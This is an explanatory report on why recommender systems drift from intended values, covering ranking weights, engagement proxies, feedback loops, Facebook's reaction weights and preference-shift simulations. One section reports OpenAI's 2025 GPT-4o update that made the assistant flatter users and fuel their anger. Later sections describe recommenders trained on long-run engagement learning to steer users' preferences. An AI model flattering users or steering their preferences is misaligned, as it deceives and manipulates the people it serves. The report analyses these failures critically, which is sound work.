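# How recommender systems drift from their intended values, and how regulators respond

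## What is a recommender system, and what values is it meant to serve?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react to them. Such systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video or song, arrange the products on a shopping site and influence which job advertisements a person sees. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, using what its operator has recorded about the user and the current situation. Social networks are the best-known setting for recommenders, but they also have features that don't depend on them, such as private messages and rules on what people may post.

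The first recommenders appeared in the mid-1990s on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, which had more posts than readers could get through. One of them, GroupLens, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each person's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix later used star ratings. But getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved hard, according to *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members in industry, universities and civil society. Designers turned instead to signals that users give without trying, such as purchases and clicks on headlines, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history. Operators have to guess what a click means, whereas a rating records a person's opinion of the item.

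### How a system builds a feed

Companies publish little about their commercial recommenders, but most share a similar design. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe a simplified version in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), drawing partly on their experience inside several large platforms. The operator starts with a pool of items, which may number in the billions, and removes those that break its rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough process called candidate generation narrows the pool to between a few hundred and a few thousand items that might suit them. A ranking model then scores each candidate, mostly by predicting what the user would do with it. Finally, a re-ranking step compares the leading items with one another to account for qualities of the feed as a whole, since ten good articles about the same politician would make a poor front page.

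X, formerly Twitter, offers the fullest public example of a recommender system. It published code in January 2026, but researchers cautioned that the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how the platform works (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). On 13 August 2026, X added the numbers that its ranking uses in production, according to a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through whose author read the code with the help of AI, the system handles a request by gathering a few thousand candidate posts, scoring them, keeping 50 and showing 35. The extra 15 allow for posts that a later visibility check will remove.

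Outsiders can run some parts of X's open-source code themselves, such as the ranker, as an X executive says in a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But they cannot confirm from the code alone that X's servers run the same version with the same settings.

### The score

At the centre of the process is a sum. For a given user and item, the model estimates the probability of each reaction that the operator has chosen to track, such as a like, a reply or a report. The ranking code multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the ranking weight, and adds up the results:

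score = Σ (weight of reaction *r* × predicted probability of reaction *r*), over all tracked reactions *r*

X describes its score as a weighted sum of predictions in its code documentation, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty separate predictions for every post. Many operators add other terms, such as one for the credibility of a source, but the weighted sum is usually the core of the score.

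How a system ranks posts depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a system tracks three reactions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for a report. It has to rank two posts for one user, a guide to mending a bicycle puncture and an angry post about cyclists who jump red lights.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
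|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puncture guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The guide scores (1 × 0.20) + (5 × 0.01) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.23. The angry post scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.31, so it ranks first. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 5 to 2 and changes nothing else, the scores become 0.20 and 0.13, and the guide ranks first, although the predictions are exactly as accurate as before. The guide ranks first whenever the reply weight is below 3.4. A designer could also leave the reply weight at 5 and put the guide first by lowering the report weight from −20 to below −100.

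### Where people put values into the system

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and an engineer can check them against what users go on to do. The engineer cannot check the weights this way. Someone has to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like, which is a decision about what the feed is for. A company may tune its weights by experiment, but someone still has to choose what the experiment should improve.

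In X's settings of August 2026, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Social Media Today lists −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −31 for a block. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some people had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also make up for how rare some actions are. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.025 to the score and the report takes away 0.0234, so the two almost cancel.

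A weight is therefore partly a preference and partly a correction for how often people take the action, so a single number reveals little about what its author wanted, though a series of revisions reveals more. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that when Twitter first released its formula in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. The company soon revised the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a ratio of 27. By August 2026 the ratio was 10. X had replaced the underlying model in the meantime, so these ratios are not on one scale, but the company was plainly reconsidering how much a reply should count. The weight also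 depends on the relationship between users. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

Values also enter through the final rules. According to the same blog, X's code multiplies the score of any post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. One little-seen post from a small account can be moved up to about fifteenth place in the feed, which helps newcomers but displaces another post. A further step weighs score against similarity to other posts, so that near-duplicates do not crowd the page. A separate set of safety rules can let a post through, put it behind a warning or drop it, and it has 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author. The reasoning is that a filter tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch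 some legitimate posts, and that this error is worse when the viewer has chosen to follow the author.

Designers also make an earlier choice about which reactions to predict. Most systems predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour during normal use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. That correlation is an assumption, and engagement is often a poor proxy for what anyone wanted.

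### Whose values?

A system's intended values are what a designer, user or regulator wants it to achieve, as distinct from what its operator trains or tunes it to maximise. Stray and colleagues made the broadest attempt to say what these might be. They merged four earlier compilations, among them a large BBC study of its users, and then put the result to a workshop of about 40 people. Their final list has six themes:

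- usefulness, including the user's control over the feed
- well-being, which ranges from mental health and belonging to plain entertainment
- legal and human rights, such as privacy, free expression and fairness
- public discourse, which takes in accuracy, diversity and civic engagement
- safety
- societal values, among them tradition, labour and environmental sustainability

Almost all the workshop's participants were based in the United States. The organisers expected this and added material from elsewhere, including African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They do not present the list as universal. Societal values hardly came up in the workshop, which may reflect who attended as much as the nature of recommenders.

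The values on the list conflict, as free expression does with safety and privacy does with usefulness. A platform that refuses to infer that a user is ill, for example, cannot direct that user to early help. Stray and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an operator can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. Should the operator override that person's stated wish to see them? Respecting the user's control would mean showing the videos, while protecting the user's health would mean withholding them. The ranking formula will implement one of these choices even if nobody has considered the question.

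People also want different things from the same feed. The person who wrote the angry post about cyclists wants readers. The company may want replies, because arguments keep people in the app, although a subscription service would care more about whether they renew next year. The reader may enjoy the argument tonight and regret the lost hour tomorrow. Readers' intentions are the hardest to establish because readers seldom state them. Operators at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control. Other creators, such as the writer of the puncture guide, want a fair share of attention and may leave if they do not get it. Recommenders also affect people who never open the app, such as the residents of a quiet village now full of visitors because of a recommender's suggestions. Regulators claim to act for society at large, but states disagree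 on what that requires, and Chinese and European rules define the values at stake quite differently.

Stray and colleagues describe in some detail how a company can build a chosen value into its system. They offer no procedure for choosing the value and call this a major open problem.

### Drift, and three routes to it

In this report, drift means a growing gap between a system's behaviour and the values intended for it. The word has no agreed legal definition. Engineers use it more narrowly, for a model that loses accuracy because the data have changed since its training. A recommender may predict replies more accurately every month even as its feed moves further from what users or designers hoped for. Because drift is judged against somebody's intentions, a change that one party calls drift may seem like an improvement to another. Intentions also change, so a system can drift even if nobody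 has modified its software.

The most familiar kind of drift begins with a proxy that was wrong from the start. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the operator optimises in place of what it wants. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was valuable to the reader. Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". The error may be small at first, but it grows as publishers learn which headlines win clicks and write more of them, much as teachers begin to teach to the test when their pupils face a decisive exam. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people use it as a target.

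A system can also change through its own effects, even if its proxy was reasonable at launch. Engineers call this a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. In the invented example, a reply weight of 5 ranks the angry post first. More people see it and reply, and the model then learns from their replies. The user who came for puncture guides now has a history full of arguments, and may have come to like them. People who write guides notice that nobody reads them. After a year the feed has changed, although no one has edited a weight.

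Someone who controls the system can also change its goal, sometimes by editing one line of a settings file. Platforms adjust their weights often, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and most such edits are ordinary maintenance. The contested ones concern who benefits. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, records accusations that Elon Musk has used his ownership of X to increase his own reach and that of his allies. It adds that when Jack Dorsey ran the company as Twitter, many conservative users believed the platform was limiting their reach. An accurate model and a well-chosen metric don't protect against this kind of change, because the system still does what the person in charge intends. Only people who hold to the earlier purpose, or to a different one,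 will see a gap between what the system does and what it should do.

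## Why does optimising for engagement miss what was intended?

For the average item, engagement is often a roughly accurate measure of value to the user. It is less reliable for items at the top of the ranking, which may rank highly because they are useful, hard to ignore, or both.

### Picking one item from a thousand

Suppose a system chooses one of 1,000 items to show a user. Each item has a value V, the good it would do the user, and an attention-grabbing appeal A, which might come from a teasing headline or a shocking picture. V and A are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Engagement equals V + A, and the system predicts it perfectly and shows the item with the highest sum.

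The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so a system that could pick by value (V) alone would deliver an average value of 3.24. The sum of value and appeal (V + A) has a standard deviation of √2, so its highest draw averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. V and A contribute equally to the sum, so on average half of the winning score, 2.29, is value. The user loses an average of 0.95 in value even though the system made no prediction errors.

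How much this matters depends on how appeal affects people. If appeal is harmless, the user still gets a value of 2.29 on average, compared with 0 from a random item. If appeal does harm equal to its size, the net benefit is V − A, which averages zero, so searching 1,000 items serves the user no better on average than picking one at random.

Engagement may also respond more strongly to appeal than to value, or less. The table shows the average result for four scores.

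| Score the system maximises | Value (V) | Appeal (A) | Net benefit if appeal is harmful (V − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| V + ½A | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| V + A | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| V + 2A | 1.45 | 2.90 | −1.45 |

A larger catalogue widens the gap. When the system picks by V + A instead of V, the user loses about 0.45 of value with ten items and about 1.4 with a million.

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, because nobody in the example has tried to influence the score. Real publishers do, and they usually need less time to add appeal than value, because rewriting a headline takes minutes while researching an article may take weeks. If their efforts doubled the spread of A and left V unchanged, the item with the highest V + A would have an average value of only 1.45 and an average appeal of 5.8. The example simplifies by treating value and appeal as unrelated. A gripping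 documentary has both, and the more often they occur together, the less value the user loses.

### Would better predictions help?

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that they would not. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and what people want, need or value. The system works as designed, so there is no fault to repair in the ordinary sense.

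Lerman attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms. People's fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than their considered judgements, so a model learns them more easily. Feedback loops then magnify small early differences between items. Across millions of users, these effects add up to outcomes that nobody chose, such as political polarisation. If she is right about the fast reactions, real platforms belong near the bottom of the table above, where appeal counts for more than value.

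Lerman concludes that collecting more behavioural data will not close the gap and that improving the predictions may widen it. The invented example supports this only in part. Random prediction errors reduce the value and the appeal of the chosen item in the same proportion, so removing the errors increases both. If appeal is harmful, better predictions still help the user when engagement responds mainly to value, as with V + ½A, but hurt the user when it responds mainly to appeal, as with V + 2A. Lerman's conclusion therefore depends on the balance between the two on a real platform, which her paper does not measure because it offers a conceptual framework rather than new data. She also acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

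### A user of two minds

An operator could object to the example by arguing that if someone keeps watching, nobody else can say the videos had little value for that person. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that people show what they want by what they choose.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host refills it to please them. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right guess.

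Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they call system 1 and system 2. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so knowing that the impulsive side may prolong the visit. Four quantities determine the outcome:

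- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more
- *W*, what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere
- *q*, the chance after each item that the reflective side still wants more
- *p*, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective side has had enough, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, over an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that the user gains nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one, until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This gives, for anyone who opens the app:

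expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness lengthens the session but reduces the user's benefit. Take *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user views 10 items on average and gains 5. If the operator raises *p* to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the gain falls to 1. If the operator instead keeps *p* at zero and raises *q* to about 0.93, by offering content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer, the session also grows to 14 items, but the gain rises to 7. An operator that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

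If the operator keeps raising *p*, the average session reaches 15 items when *p* is five-sixths, and the user's expected gain is then zero. Any further increase makes the visit a loss, so the user's reflective side stops opening the app. The operator sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who give up an addictive product overnight, and remark that those who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

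Moreishness is not always bad for the user, since content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If *v* in the example rises by 0.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, engagement and the user's benefit both grow until *p* is about 0.55. Beyond that, the benefit falls while engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, so engagement is no longer a good guide to the user's benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume an operator that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They point out that a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed with a browser plug-in would face the same difficulty. They also assume that users can judge what a visit is worth on average, and that the mix of items does not change during a session. Their most contestable premise is that a person's real preferences are those of their reflective side. Someone who thinks a mindless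 evening needs no justification will reject this premise, and nothing in the model supports it.

There is some evidence of such divided users. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the news-rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they made one that had more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers chose these participants because they showed a gap between what they said and what they did, and left out four people who did not, so the study helps explain how people experience the conflict but cannot show how common it is.

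### What it takes to retrain a feed

Users can influence what a recommender shows them by ignoring what they do not want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much effort this takes. In one example, a user opens a music app at work to hear something calm, but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The app earns more from the singer because the user listens for longer. To get calm music, the user has to refuse the singer's songs often enough for the algorithm to adjust, and each refusal means giving up a song the user would have enjoyed.

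Shirali models this as a game in which the reflective side decides whether to engage, the impulsive side determines for how long, and the algorithm responds to maximise engagement. Suppose the tempting item gives the user a reward of *a* and the better item a larger reward of *b*. When the tastes of other users push the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item, refusing it is worthwhile only for a user who looks more than *b*/(*b* − *a*) steps ahead. This threshold rises from 5 steps for rewards of 4 and 5 to 10 steps for rewards of 9 and 10, because the user gives up almost as much by refusing as the better item will later bring. Less patient users accept the tempting item and so serve the algorithm's objective.

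A button that lets users register disapproval can reduce the burden, even if it takes some effort to press, because they no longer have to refuse every tempting item. In the case with rewards of 4 and 5, suppose the tempting item holds people twice as long as the better one and pressing the button reduces the user's reward by 0.5. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item is and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. He also leaves out content creators. Real users probably face a harder task, because they have to guess how skipping a song will affect their recommendations. A button also helps only the few people who use such controls.

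### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to replace its proxy with a better one in 2018. On 11 January it began changing its News Feed to favour what friends and family share over unpaid posts from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). The head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the purpose was to help people connect with one another rather than consume media alone. Mosseri said when announcing the change that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show those higher.

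In 2017 Facebook was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents. The decline was a commercial worry, but the company was not simply trying to keep people on the site for longer. At the end of January 2018 it publicised a fall in the time they spent there (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*).

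Facebook still had to build its new metric, "meaningful social interactions", from things it could count. From 2016 users could respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like, and from 2017 each of these reactions counted as much as five likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of the leaked documents, gives the weights of January 2018 as 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a text comment, against 1 for a like. At those weights, a 2% chance that a viewer will write a 30-point comment adds as much to a post's score as a 60% chance of a like. A comment is good evidence that a post has started a conversation, but people also comment to insult each other, and Facebook's staff considered toxic comments technically difficult to detect automatically.

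Employees warned of the risk early. In late 2017 one asked on an internal message board whether the planned weight for reactions would make the feed more controversial than agreeable, according to a news report distributed by Canal Meio, a Brazilian newsletter. Merrill and Oremus quote another warning, that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on low-quality civic news, on misinformation about politics and health, and on toxic posts. The reactions were also hard to interpret, because Mark Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use "angry" for things they disliked, yet each use led the system to show them more of the same.

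Facebook lowered the weight in stages.

| Date | Weight of "angry", in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | also 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | also 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | also 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" raised to 2 |

The last two steps could have come sooner. From July 2019, employees circulated proposals to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they seemed safer, but the company dropped the plan just before extending it worldwide. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions. Not everyone at the company thought anger was a fault in a post, and one employee observed that protest movements against corrupt governments may need posts that make people angry. The company finally changed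 its decision because further research found that people consistently disliked receiving "angry" reactions on their own posts.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's headline for singling out the "angry" emoji when Facebook had raised the weight of all five. Reason (2021) pointed out that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so at equal weights "love" influenced the feed about 25 times as much. These criticisms fairly correct any claim that the formula mainly rewarded rage, but they do not show that the weight was harmless. "Angry" reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post, which gained from a weight that barely affected the rest of the feed.

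After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, user activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that safety and engagement had not been in tension. But they give no figures, and Facebook changed other signals at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been posting to push items up the feed because even a full stop earned 15 points. Still, the documents suggest that rewarding anger had brought Facebook little or no extra activity, at least by 2020.

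They also describe weights that had little to do with what users valued. Facebook often set high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, and a live video could count for up to 600 times its normal value as a signal. Attempts to hold back harmful posts could fail because the formula had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's usual penalty was to halve the score of a post it judged to be bad, and half a billion points was still enough for the top of the feed.

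### The case for engagement

There are serious reasons to optimise for engagement. Partnership on AI observes that nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, whether it depends on advertising, subscriptions or donations. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster that does not need to sell its audience's attention in Britain, relies on engagement in its recommendations. People do click on things because they are useful, and a heated discussion may be about something that matters. In the example of 1,000 items, picking by V + A delivers about 70% of the value that a perfect system could, using data that users produce without being asked.

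Instead of relying on engagement, operators can ask users what they value. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they are with its suggestions. The operator trains a model to predict the answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score. But people do not open an app to fill in surveys, and the more questions they get, the fewer they answer. With so few answers, the predictions are much less accurate than predictions of clicks. Some kinds of people also answer more readily than others, which biases the results. Kim and colleagues note that nobody can rate everything in a feed, and that opinions about a handful of posts do not transfer easily to the rest.

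An accurate measure of the wrong thing can be better than a poor measure of the right one, depending on how poor the second measure is and how much harm appeal does. Suppose, in the example, that a survey measures V with random errors as large as the spread of V. Picking by the survey delivers a value of 2.29, the same as picking by engagement, but with no extra appeal. If the errors are three times as large, the survey delivers only 1.02. Engagement is then the better guide if appeal is harmless, but the survey is better if appeal does harm equal to its size, because picking by engagement then has a net benefit of zero. The dispute therefore depends partly on evidence about harm. An audit of Twitter cited by Lerman found that ranking by engagement amplified divisive posts and left users less satisfied. The calculation also assumes that survey errors are random, and it overstates the value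 of surveys if the people who answer differ from those who do not.

### When ratings reward flattery

Direct ratings can fail in much the same way as clicks, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The relative weights of these signals shape the assistant's behaviour much as ranking weights shape a feed.

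On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

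The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The signal was informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to the assistant's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish tests that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

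A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but users still give it before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's trial of its update had the same weakness. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impressions against. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI relied on those users' approval and released the update.

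## How do feedback loops and changes of control cause drift over time?

A recommender learns from clicks, but users can click only on items that it has shown them. Its training data therefore mix users' tastes with the system's earlier choices, and each round of training builds on that mixture. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), an early simulation study, found that repeated training on such data made users behave more alike. The effect was strongest among users who benefited least from the recommendations.

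### Two topics in an urn

Suppose a user likes cooking and football equally, and the system has recorded one click on each. It shows one video at a time, choosing each topic with a probability equal to its share of past clicks, and the user clicks on whatever appears. This process is called Pólya's urn, after a model in which a person draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

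The first video is equally likely to be about either topic. If it is about cooking, that topic then has two of the three clicks, so the next video is about cooking with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two videos are both about cooking is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are about football is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

The same pattern holds for any number of videos. A particular sequence of *n* videos, *k* of them about cooking, has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly *k* cooking videos is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k* from 0 to *n*. After 99 videos, for example, the number about cooking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. In the long run, each feed's share of cooking videos settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere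 between 0 and 1.

For half of such users, one topic ends up filling more than three-quarters of the feed, and for one in five it fills more than 90%. An engineer who read the logs of one of these users would conclude that the user was a devoted football fan, although the user's taste never changed. The engineer would not see the drift in the platform's totals either, because across many users each topic still gets about half the clicks.

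Early clicks change a topic's share the most, with the first moving it by 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one. A system that starts with more recorded clicks is steadier. If it started with ten on each topic, the long-run share would stay between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the system responds to past clicks. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a version of the urn model in which exposure follows past clicks raised to a power *q*. At *q* = 2, a topic that leads by two clicks to one gets 80% of the exposure instead of 67%. One topic eventually gets all the clicks if *q* is above 1, while the shares return to balance if it is below 1. A ranker that always shows the topic with the most clicks behaves like an urn with a very large *q*, so the topic that gets the first click gets all the exposure from then on.

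### Loops on real platforms

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 automated accounts on TikTok in the summer of 2024. Each account used a language model to check whether a video's description and hashtags matched its assigned interest. If they did, the account liked the video, rewatched it and followed its creator. Otherwise it skipped the video after watching 5–10% of it. TikTok usually began showing many more matching videos within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing.

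Fourteen of the accounts had two interests, gaming and food, and responded to both in the same way. Of two that began on 16 July, one got 79% gaming videos and 1% food, while the other got 81% food and less than 1% gaming. The urn predicts this kind of scatter, although Baumann and colleagues did not set out to test that prediction. But chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because gaming came out ahead in 11 of the 14 accounts. TikTok may have more gaming videos, or may classify them more easily.

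These feeds narrowed, but on average about a third of the videos shown to the two-interest accounts still matched neither interest. The accounts also behaved far more consistently than people, who get bored. *PersonaAct* (2026) simulated users on the Chinese video site Bilibili and found that content diversity fell by 20% and 40% for two personas after 800 interactions. Yet *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok feeds were narrow within a session but covered a much broader set of topics over longer periods.

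Simulations can cover longer periods, but they need assumptions about how people choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories and simulated two further years, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month. Each user's consumption became more concentrated over time, however much the user relied on the recommender. But at the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly than those who relied on them less, so a comparison made only at that point would suggest that recommenders increase diversity.

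The decline does not show that the recommender was to blame, because Barlacchi and colleagues also ran simulations in which users never relied on it. When choosing for themselves, the simulated users mostly picked things that they or everybody else had often chosen before, which is also a feedback loop. The evidence about whole markets is clearer. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, inequality between products, on a standard measure from 0 to 1, ended at 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and at 0.95 when everybody did.

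### A reminder to go to bed

The best evidence from a live platform comes from a campaign to encourage users to sleep, which backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

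During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it adjusted their feeds once the campaign produced the missing evidence.

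They support this by noting that the feeds shifted for weeks towards gaming, anime and sport and away from books and news. The effect of the reminder alone should have faded sooner. But the lasting increase for celebrity entertainment, 0.6% of its usual share, was much smaller than the 3.9% for gaming. People who stay up later may watch more gaming videos, which would change the mix without any discovery about celebrities. The experiment shows that the campaign had lasting effects, but it is still an inference that the system's learning caused them.

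### When the user's taste changes too

The urn model assumes that the user's taste is fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) drops this assumption and lets each recommendation change the user's later interest in similar items. A loop is degenerate if the user's interest in something can move arbitrarily far from where it began, towards either fascination or disgust. Such a change in what a user wants, caused partly by what the system showed, is called preference shift.

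Such a shift can happen by accident, but training a system to maximise engagement over a long period gives it an incentive to cause one. Suppose a user with varied tastes produces 5 units of engagement per session. Two sessions of steering, which produce only 3 units each, would turn the user into a predictable fan who produces 8 per session. A system that maximises engagement one session at a time will never steer, because 3 is less than 5. Over ten sessions, however, steering produces 70 units rather than 50, and its total is higher from the fourth session onwards. The system needs no concept of manipulation, because training reinforces whichever sequence of recommendations produces more engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives making users more predictable as an example of manipulative behaviour.

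Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a recommender could shift its users' preferences. Each preference is a direction on a circle, and users value items more the closer they point to that direction. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Those whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. A system trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement moved users' preferences to one spot, far from where they had started. A system trained only on the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

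Carroll and colleagues judge such changes without defining a good preference. They list "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust, and measure how far a system departs from them. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is how the user would have changed with a feed of random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The measure is how much the user would have valued the same items with the safe preferences instead of the ones the system produced. The table gives the average totals per simulated user.

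| System | Value by the user's current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, rewarded for staying near safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scores best in the first column, the only one a company would normally measure. But its users ended up with items that had no value by their original standards. Adding the two safe-shift measures to the training target reversed this, though engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestricted long-run system.

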